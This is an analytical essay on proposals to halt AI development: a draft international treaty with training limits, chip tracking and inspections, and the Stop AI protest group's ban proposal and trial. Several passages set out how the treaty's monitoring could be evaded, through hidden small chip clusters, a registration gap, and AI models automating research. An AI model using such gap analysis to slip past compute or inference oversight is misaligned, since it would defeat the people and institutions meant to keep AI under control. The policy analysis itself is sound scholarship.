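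The biggest weakness may be that AI systems are starting to do AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence through their own work. METR's review of Anthropic's July 2026 models makes that harder to assume. Interviewing a company's scientists won't reveal much if its models come up with the ideas. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that developers include a ban on AI research in the rules their models follow. This might work for a model that runs only on its developer's machines, but it would work badly for one that anyone can download and retrain. Peter Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

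### Free speech and safety research

In the United States, a research ban would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 pause letter, raises the argument that because the amendment protects people's right to receive information, a company that gathers data lawfully may also have a right to train a model on it. The commentary calls the argument good but untested. The argument concerns training and does not directly address a researcher's right to publish.

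The history of cryptography is more relevant to restrictions on publication. From 1954 the American government treated encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. When Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm with its source code, the State Department told him to register as an arms dealer. In 1996 a federal district court ruled in his favour, accepting that source code is speech. By then activists had printed encryption algorithms on T-shirts and put free encryption software online, and in 2000 the government dropped most of its controls. *Restricting Dangerous Research* concludes that courts would probably reject a ban on publishing AI algorithms, though the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

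Scher and colleagues respond by citing nuclear law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen creates it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates free speech. A 1951 law also lets officials forbid inventors from disclosing or even using their own inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography.

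So American law offers some support to both sides. A government would face less legal risk if it began by restricting funding and computing. It can refuse grants, as the United States did from 2014 to 2017 for experiments that might make viruses more dangerous, and it can regulate what companies run on their chips without telling anyone what to say. These measures would slow most research, but they would not stop a paper that relied on mathematics or a very small experiment.

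Enforcement would also give the state new powers over scientists, including interviews and checks on where they work. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments already regulate an enormous number of things, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nuclear treaties mostly restrict states, while a treaty banning AI research would apply inside universities.

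A ban might also stop research that makes AI safer. Brookings argued that the United States should stay at the forefront partly to identify and reduce the risks. Scher and colleagues would leave most alignment research legal, and one condition they suggest for ending the halt is that the field has had years of success at solving alignment problems. But the same method often improves both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed this method largely to make AI follow human wishes, and it also made chatbots far more useful. An international office would have to decide whether to permit similar methods.

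A more serious drawback is that scientists could study only systems of roughly today's strength. They would have many more years to work, but could not test their ideas on the systems that worry them most. Scher and colleagues think building those systems to study them is too risky, since the first ones might be neither aligned nor controllable. The loss is small if lessons from present models carry over to stronger ones. If they don't, research on present models may not be informative, but people might not survive experiments on stronger ones.

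### What happened when people stopped research before

The halt to recombinant DNA experiments that the Future of Life Institute cited began in 1974, when a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop combining genetic material from different organisms. Soviet scientists continued their own experiments. The rules that scientists wrote at Asilomar the next year depended on the danger of each kind of experiment and kept some off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. The disaster some had feared did not happen. Biologists could agree on rules because they knew how to contain a microbe in a laboratory, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares believe nobody knows how to contain a superintelligence.

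Human cloning is a better example of a long prohibition. After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries outlawed cloning to produce a child, and nobody has credibly shown that they have done it. It may be possible, since Chinese scientists announced the birth of cloned monkeys in 2018. The same year, another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, revealed that he had helped create gene-edited babies, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. So individuals do sometimes defy such taboos. But few people want a cloned child, and armies and companies have little to gain from one, whereas they have a great deal to gain from better AI.

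The record is much worse for biological weapons, which offered a military advantage. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, banned countries from developing them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly kept developing the weapons for two decades. Its programme, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the deception in 1992.

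Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice any large secret AI effort. Biopreparat is a reason not to be too confident of that. Their draft includes measures the convention lacked, such as inspections and asylum for whistleblowers, and the 1989 defection suggests whistleblowers can matter a lot. They concede that a few researchers working on an alternative kind of AI would be much harder to find.

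*Restricting Dangerous Research* explains why nuclear secrecy worked comparatively well in the early Cold War. A few designs saved years of experiments, officials could recognise a dangerous number or drawing when they saw it, and a bomb required large facilities and rare materials. The review finds AI research harder to control in all these respects. Its conclusion about facilities may be too pessimistic, because frontier training still takes thousands of specialised chips. But developing new algorithms often takes very few, so governments would find a ban on research much harder to enforce than a limit on training.

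### Relinquishment and artificial suffering

Others have called for an end to whole lines of research on different grounds. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause mass destruction using knowledge alone, without rare materials, because the things they made could copy themselves. He also worried that intelligent machines might replace us. He proposed "relinquishment", in which people would give up pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath, and governments would verify compliance.

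In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He was concerned for the machines, and feared that developers would make conscious systems in vast numbers before anyone understood what they felt. He wanted researchers to refine the moratorium as they learned more, so it could end early or continue past 2050. Unlike MIRI's treaty, his moratorium would not cover a superintelligence that felt nothing, but it would forbid research leading to a small conscious program that threatened nobody, even though the treaty could allow such a program.

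## A draft treaty: how a ban would be checked and enforced

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty of fifteen articles that proposes who might detect violations of a ban on AI research and how they might do it. They offer the treaty as an illustration for governments to rewrite, and they call its numerical limits guesses.

The countries that joined would form a coalition under an Executive Council. The council would start with the United States and China as members and could add others. It could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the coalition's technical staff. The staff would keep a register of AI chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. In an emergency their director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

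Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make it hard to sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it accepts international inspections of its nuclear sites.

### The limits on training

The treaty would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to open its code and data to review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs wouldn't need permission. The treaty would separately limit further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The weights of many such models are public, so governments couldn't stop people from using them, but they could prevent large modifications.

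The middle rule would be a big change for other countries. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized general model would need approval from both an American and a Chinese official.

Several well-known models are over the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap dozens of warships that exceeded its limits. The AI treaty is milder on this point, since companies could keep running their existing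 models.

### Why the limit is sixteen chips

A limit on training would achieve little if people could train large models in secret, so the treaty would also restrict how many chips anyone could keep outside monitored sites. It would allow at most the equivalent of sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that companies commonly use for AI. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Simple arithmetic connects the two limits. Suppose a training run needs C FLOP, and someone has N chips that can each perform s operations a second. If the chips achieve a fraction u of their top speed, the run takes

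t = C / (N × s × u)

An H100 performs about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. At 50% use, sixteen of them perform about 7.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> a second, so they would need about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | When the coalition would have registered clusters this large |
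|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 234 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 234 days | 64 years | Never |

Someone with sixteen chips could therefore pass the lower limit unnoticed, but would need years to pass the upper one. With 1,000 unmonitored chips, they could train a forbidden model in under a month. Scher and colleagues estimate half these times because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The treaty would count each 8-bit operation in full, so two years is the better estimate for a determined cheat with sixteen chips to pass the upper limit.

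The margin also depends on the research ban, which is meant to stop training methods from improving. Sixteen chips at 50% use perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year. If methods kept improving threefold a year, after about fifteen months a one-year run on those chips could produce a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today.

The last column of the table shows a gap in the registration rules. One article gives countries 120 days to register every cluster of more than sixteen chips, but the more detailed timetable in an appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100. Ninety hidden chips using 16-bit arithmetic could finish a forbidden run in under nine months, before the two-year deadline. One such run would probably do little harm, since the resulting model would be weaker than many that people already have.

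In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described an earlier version with a limit of eight chips. A lower limit is safer but harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. The technical staff could propose returning to eight if sixteen proved too many.

### How inspectors would find the chips and check their use

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city and needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate centres with as few as 10,000 chips. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody had secretly converted one into a data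 centre.

To find smaller clusters, governments would rely more on records. Owners would have to report their chips, and investigators would compare the reports with sales data from chip and server makers. New chips would be easier to track, because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine TSMC needs to print the circuits. Scher guesses that about three factories produce all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could track everything that leaves them.

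Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower number is enough for 6,250 sets of sixteen. They suggest paying owners who hand over chips and having police pose as buyers or sellers, but Scher admits it is unclear whether governments could find all the small data centres.

Inspectors would then need to know what the chips at monitored sites were doing. In a large training run, groups of chips work on different pieces of data and constantly send each other the changes they calculate for the model's weights. Groups of chips that only run a finished model need to exchange very little data. So if inspectors allowed only slow connections between groups, a data centre could keep running chatbots but couldn't efficiently train a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure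 power use, and repeat a small part of the declared work elsewhere to see if the results matched. If no method was good enough for a site, its owner would have to switch off the chips.

Scher describes these techniques as early-stage research. Slow connections would no longer be a safeguard if someone learned to train well over them, so the treaty would ban research on that. Chips that securely reported their own activity would make inspections much less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think such chips are probably two to five years away.

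### Checking researchers when AI does research

Each country would have an agency that kept in contact with researchers in related fields and punished people who did forbidden work. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics and monitor where they were employed. An interviewee's home government could observe the interview. Some organisations might have to accept resident auditors. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum in other member countries.

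These checks are practical only if they cover few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to restricted research, and that probably only hundreds are critical to building frontier models. Even so, Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

Because there are so few experts, a secret project would struggle to recruit them unnoticed, and any recruit could become an informer. AI that does research weakens both safeguards, because a project could use ten people and thousands of copies of a model. METR judges that Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research, which suggests that governments should take this possibility seriously now.

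An AI that does research still needs chips, so inspectors could do some of the checking in data centres. But their methods are designed to distinguish training from inference, and a model that is inventing a better training algorithm is performing inference, as it does when it answers any other request. Inspectors would have to look at what people were asking the model to do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. They expect this to be more invasive and say it might become impossible. Monitoring requests would be easiest for models that run only on their developers' machines, since many AI companies already watch for users who want help with biological weapons.

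The sixteen-chip allowance makes the problem worse. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so one person could run such a model without any monitoring. When they weren't running it, the same chips could do the computation for all the experiments behind the transformer about 17 times a day. They wouldn't necessarily produce another transformer, but this capacity means the number of skilled people is no longer a good estimate of how many could break the research ban.

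The plan for checking researchers would probably no longer work in its 2025 form. The limits on training are more robust, because someone who gets a new method from an AI still needs chips to train a large model with it. A treaty written today would probably need to allow fewer unmonitored chips and supervise some inference. Neither change would do much about open models that people have already downloaded.

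### What would stay legal

People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep the chips that run them. The largest data centres could stay where they are under supervision, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Hobbyists with a few gaming computers would be far below the limit. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, would remain legal. The technical staff could let a maker of self-driving cars exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under supervision, unless a council member vetoed it.

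These permissions would depend heavily on officials' judgment, because the treaty's definitions are broad. It defines AI as computer systems that perform tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues concede that this may be too broad and say it should not apply to spellcheckers. But if the treaty banned only machine learning, researchers might develop a different kind of AI to get around it. The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody can safely test for. It therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

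### What would happen to violators

A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and ask for an inspection. The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the suspected country would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. While the United States and China were the council's only members, each could block inspections of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own satellites, spies and informers. The treaty would forbid members to interfere with one another's satellites or to hide anything from them.

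Punishment would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The attacking member would have to state its reasons publicly and stop once the danger was over. Other members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression, and the council would review each attack. Yudkowsky proposed a less detailed version of this in 2023, when he called for airstrikes. Scher and colleagues believe that being explicit about force makes it a better deterrent.

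Their precedents include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran did not have nuclear weapons, so these precedents are a poor guide to how anyone could safely respond to a secret data centre in China or the United States, which both have them.

A country could leave with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face an attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. The authors worry that a country could do what North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They mention that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, but they left this out of the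 draft.

The treaty has no end date. The suggested conditions for lifting its limits include sustained progress in alignment, expert agreement that alignment methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place even if the other thought the conditions had been met.

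### Objections to the treaty

China or the United States might sign the treaty and then cheat. Scher replies that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage. This will persuade a government that shares MIRI's pessimism about alignment. A government that trusts its own scientists to control the system might see the treaty as a chance to win while its rivals have stopped development. A lot of money is also at stake. Scher guesses that the AI industry is around thirty times as large as the market for ozone-depleting chemicals was when governments agreed to ban them.

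A country might also cheat openly by throwing out the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass the training limit in six hours. A run a thousand times larger, at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, would take about eight months at the same rate. That would give other countries some time to respond, though less if the cheating country had more chips or better methods. Scher and colleagues note that if governments destroyed all the chips and the means of making them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a weaker treaty because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and they think monitoring can work.

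The treaty would also give governments more power over computing and research. Its drafters respond mainly that the current race is more dangerous, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight to limit abuse. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that they would forbid governments to build superintelligence too. They think a ban could be unobtrusive if it came soon, while advanced AI still needs huge numbers of chips.

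These replies address future superintelligence better than the abuse of existing AI. A government could use today's models to watch its own citizens, and inspectors looking for illegal training would have no reason to object. The arrangement would also favour the two leading powers, the United States and China. The technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both, while other countries would have no right to this information and would need the two powers' permission to train medium-sized models.

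Others would prefer a shorter pause, after which AI systems would do the alignment research. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and Anthropic still has one. Scher and colleagues accept that the approach might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more careful, but they think early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones may be too dangerous to build. They also doubt that people could safely get useful research out of a system they didn't trust.

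The two plans overlap more than they appear to. The treaty would allow most alignment research and the continued use of existing models, so scientists could have those models work on alignment throughout the halt. The plans differ on whether to build stronger models for that purpose. Scher and colleagues concede that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though they would prepare for a longer one in case the problem proves harder.

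### What the United States and China have agreed

The authors did not expect governments to accept the full treaty soon. They sketched a path towards it that starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, followed by secure communication between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits on training would come later.

The US and Chinese governments took a few of the early steps in 2026. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name doesn't imply that they were about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation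 On AI* (2026), Trump uses the phrase as a new name for AI in general, and the Chinese statement uses only "AI". The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump still opposed worldwide rules, while Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate on safety.

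The most specific commitment concerned weapons. The day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The commitment resembles a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Udinmwen wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the new commitment would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

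None of these agreements limits training or allows foreign inspectors into data centres. The United States also tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, as BigGo Finance noted. Under the draft treaty, China could normally buy chips if it accepted monitoring. Without a treaty, export restrictions may encourage Chinese companies to smuggle chips or make their own, and both would make the world's chips harder to track later.

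## Stop AI: a permanent ban on general-purpose AI

Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but let people keep existing models. Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants governments to destroy many of those models. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started the group in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, but the head of PauseAI US says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in their protests (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

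### Destroying models and everything they have made

Under Stop AI's written proposal, governments would shut down all work on general-purpose models at or above GPT-4's level, destroy the existing ones and permanently ban new ones. They would begin with every neural network that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-4. They would also dissolve companies that only develop general-purpose AI, close the relevant divisions of other companies, and track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons.

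The group would separately ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and destroy any that already exists. It wants to stop scams, faked pornography, false videos of politicians and the copying of artists' work. But someone would have to recognise the material to destroy it, and the group itself tells readers they can't know whether AI wrote the proposal. The ban might also cover automatic translation and captions, since AI produces that text too.

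Several of Stop AI's other demands are milder. Members of a profession could vote to keep an AI tool out of their work to protect their jobs. Governments would forbid AI in mass surveillance, and in fields such as insurance claims if bias made it do more harm than good. These rules would be almost pointless if the ban left hardly any AI, so the group seems to expect many narrow tools to remain.

A new federal agency would protect Americans from AI. Its members would need expert knowledge, could not benefit from AI's development, and would have to believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. An official who came to doubt this would no longer qualify, so the agency would have trouble recognizing if the ban became unnecessary.

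### What a limit of 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP would leave

Stop AI expects better training methods to make its first limit obsolete. As a precaution, it would lower the limit for all neural networks to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP and phase out existing systems above it. The group would like to avoid an infrastructure collapse, but considers one better than extinction, so it prefers a fast phase-out to a slow one.

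A common estimate of the computation in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of training examples. When a simple network processes an example, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more operations for each. Networks that use the same weight many times per example need more than this.

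A program that recognises handwritten digits, a common exercise for beginners, might have 100,000 parameters. Training it on 60,000 images, each shown ten times, takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, which the limit would allow. Further training would cross the limit during the 28th pass through the images. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by present standards, would cross it after training on about 167 words or pieces of words.

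| Computation | FLOP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training the digit recogniser | 3.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | about a third |
| Training a million-parameter network on a million examples | 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 6 times |
| All the experiments in the transformer paper | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 40 million times |
| Training GPT-4 | about 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 trillion times |

Better methods don't explain a limit this low. Ho and colleagues measured a threefold improvement per year, and a limit that started at 10<sup>25</sup> and fell at that rate would take about 27 years to reach 10<sup>12</sup>.

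Stop AI may have chosen its limit of 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP by mistake. The group describes this amount as similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and gives Watson's power as 80 teraFLOPs. That figure is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, while the limit is a total for a whole training run. Watson could perform 10<sup>12</sup> operations in about an eightieth of a second. If Stop AI meant to limit a machine's speed to a trillion operations per second, a developer could perform about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in a year, enough to train many useful narrow systems. But the group writes about the computation used in training, so a total is the more natural reading.

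This makes it hard to accept at face value the group's answer that it would "not necessarily" ban all AI, "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." The limit would cover almost everything that people now call AI, except programs that don't use neural networks, such as many route planners and simple statistical models. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* notes in a correction that the groups it discusses do not all oppose every form of AI. That may be true of Stop AI's intentions, since it says it wants to leave room for specialised tools, but its proposed limit would prevent most of them. The group's public message is also much narrower than its proposal. On its Bluesky profile in January 2026, Stop AI asked for a permanent global ban on superintelligence.

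### The argument from unprovable safety

Stop AI wants the ban to be permanent because no experiment can show that a superintelligence will stay safe forever. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI (2025) put the burden of proving "absolute safety" on developers.

The claim about experiments is true of every technology. Engineers can't prove by experiment that a bridge will stand forever, and doctors can't prove that a new drug will never cause harm decades later. A test only shows how something behaved under the test's conditions. Requiring proof of permanent safety for every technology would mean giving up most of the ones we have.

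The argument is much better if it applies only to things that might kill everyone. People can learn from a collapsed bridge and build a stronger one, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Even so, the standard is very strict. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They relied on calculations that it would not, because they could not check by experiment first. Stop AI's rule would have forbidden the test, which some readers may count in the rule's favour.

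A demand for absolute proof also counts against refusing to build superintelligence. Nobody can prove that people will stay safe forever without it, since they might die in a pandemic that a very capable AI might have prevented. The two risks may be far from equal, but comparing them requires estimating how likely each is. The press release cites one estimate, a 19% chance of extinction, which it attributes to a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. If the true figure is anywhere near that, it is a much stronger reason to stop than the absence of proof.

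In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one organiser makes the case more carefully. The organiser would accept a long-term risk below some "reasonably tiny" threshold, which on its own supports a ban that could be lifted if someone showed that the risk was low enough. But the organiser thinks nobody ever could, and puts the eventual chance of extinction above 99%. On this view, machines thrive in conditions that would kill us, such as extreme temperatures, and the parts best at getting themselves reproduced will spread. No control system could correct all the harmful effects, so failures would accumulate.

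If the chance of a fatal failure is a constant p each year, the chance of at least one within n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If the yearly risk p stays at 0.1%, the total risk P passes 99% after about 4,600 years. But the yearly risk might not stay constant. If the risk were 1% over the first century and halved in each century after that, the total would never reach 2%. The organiser concedes that the rate of failure is unknown, so the 99% figure depends on the claim that people can't keep improving their control. Proving that claim would be about as hard as proving that a superintelligence is safe.

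A commenter objected that only a fringe minority of experts, even among those who worry about AI, believe the 99% figure, and that citing it would make the group easy to dismiss. The organiser broadly agreed with the criticism of how the group had presented its case, and also thought a prediction the group had publicised, of AGI within a year, made no sense.

The argument justifies keeping superintelligence off limits until someone can show that the risk is very small, but not destroying image generators or models like GPT-4 that people have used for years. Stop AI includes these because it says general-purpose models could in principle automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence. This is a reasonable worry about the strongest models of 2026, but GPT-4 is far too weak to automate AI research.

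### Nonviolence and the 3.5% claim

Stop AI plans to win by getting 3.5% of the American population, roughly 12 million people, into active, peaceful protest. The 3.5% figure comes from research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on movements that tried to overthrow governments. The group also cites Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones.

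Chenoweth is more cautious about the 3.5% figure than many activists are. The figure describes past movements, and *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) calls it a tendency rather than a law. A movement in Bahrain apparently failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, and organisation, momentum and leadership probably mattered about as much as size. A Commons Library guide quotes Chenoweth's earlier point that large protests usually have much wider public support behind them, so getting 3.5% of the population onto the streets may be more a sign of success than its cause.

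It is also unclear how well the research applies to AI. Persuading a government to ban a technology is different from removing the government, and other countries could continue the work. Stop AI cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. The organiser sensibly replied that answering a poll takes little commitment. The respondents also had not endorsed a limit that would outlaw most neural networks.

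The group's other plan needs far fewer people. Stop AI claims that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. It cites the precedent of Just Stop Oil, whose members blocked British roads before the government agreed to issue no new oil and gas licences. But Labour had promised this in its 2024 manifesto before winning the election, so it is hard to know how much the roadblocks contributed. The organiser expected less from blockades and hoped mainly to annoy OpenAI and attract attention.

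### The blockade of OpenAI and the trial

Stop AI blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. The protesters planned to keep returning until a court held them in custody, and then to plead necessity at trial. This defence excuses a crime committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists have tried it with mixed results.

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, Reichstadter locked OpenAI's front doors with a steel chain through the handles, and he and others sat down in front of them. The offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain, as the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering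 with Business After Chaining Doors* recounts.

One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years. She believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. She was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned a necessity defense and had subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but a court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness.

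In June 2026 the jury found her guilty of all four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer said the judge later dismissed the interference charge because of free-speech concerns. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail but would serve seven, because each day counted double. She could do 128 hours of community service instead of paying her fines, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

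She went to jail on 14 August, aged 69. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. She was probably the first to be sentenced to jail for one, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI.

The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety to get what they want. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, called the trial farcical, because a nonviolent protester went to jail while executives who say their products may cause extinction did not. Holdo (2026) quotes both and sides with Kaufmyn in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*

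The office was closed that Saturday, so chaining its doors endangered few people, which weakens the prosecution's talk of danger. The plea of necessity is also weaker, because the protest prevented little or no AI development. It was much more useful as publicity. The defendants told KQED that they were going to court to raise awareness, and Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* later broadcast an interview with Kaufmyn from jail. She spoke about surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the use of AI in Gaza as well as extinction.

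### Breakdown and a turn to City Hall

The group nearly fell apart before the trial. In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of its leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. OpenAI locked down its offices that month after threats that the authorities believed came from him. Stop AI publicly warned that he might get a weapon. He missed a court hearing and disappeared, and Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing.

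Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. Reichstadter nevertheless appeared beside Kaufmyn when her trial opened, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group.

In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. The suspect had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it firmly said yes, and that he then stopped posting. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if it doesn't call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame such attacks on the mere existence of protest groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns could make violence more likely.

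Stop AI has kept its promise to condemn violence. But its written defense of nonviolence is mainly that peaceful protest works better, and in the same document the group argues that criminal records won't matter if everyone is dead. A member who decided that peaceful protest was failing would find little in the document to dissuade them from violence. A moral objection to hurting people would be a more reliable safeguard.

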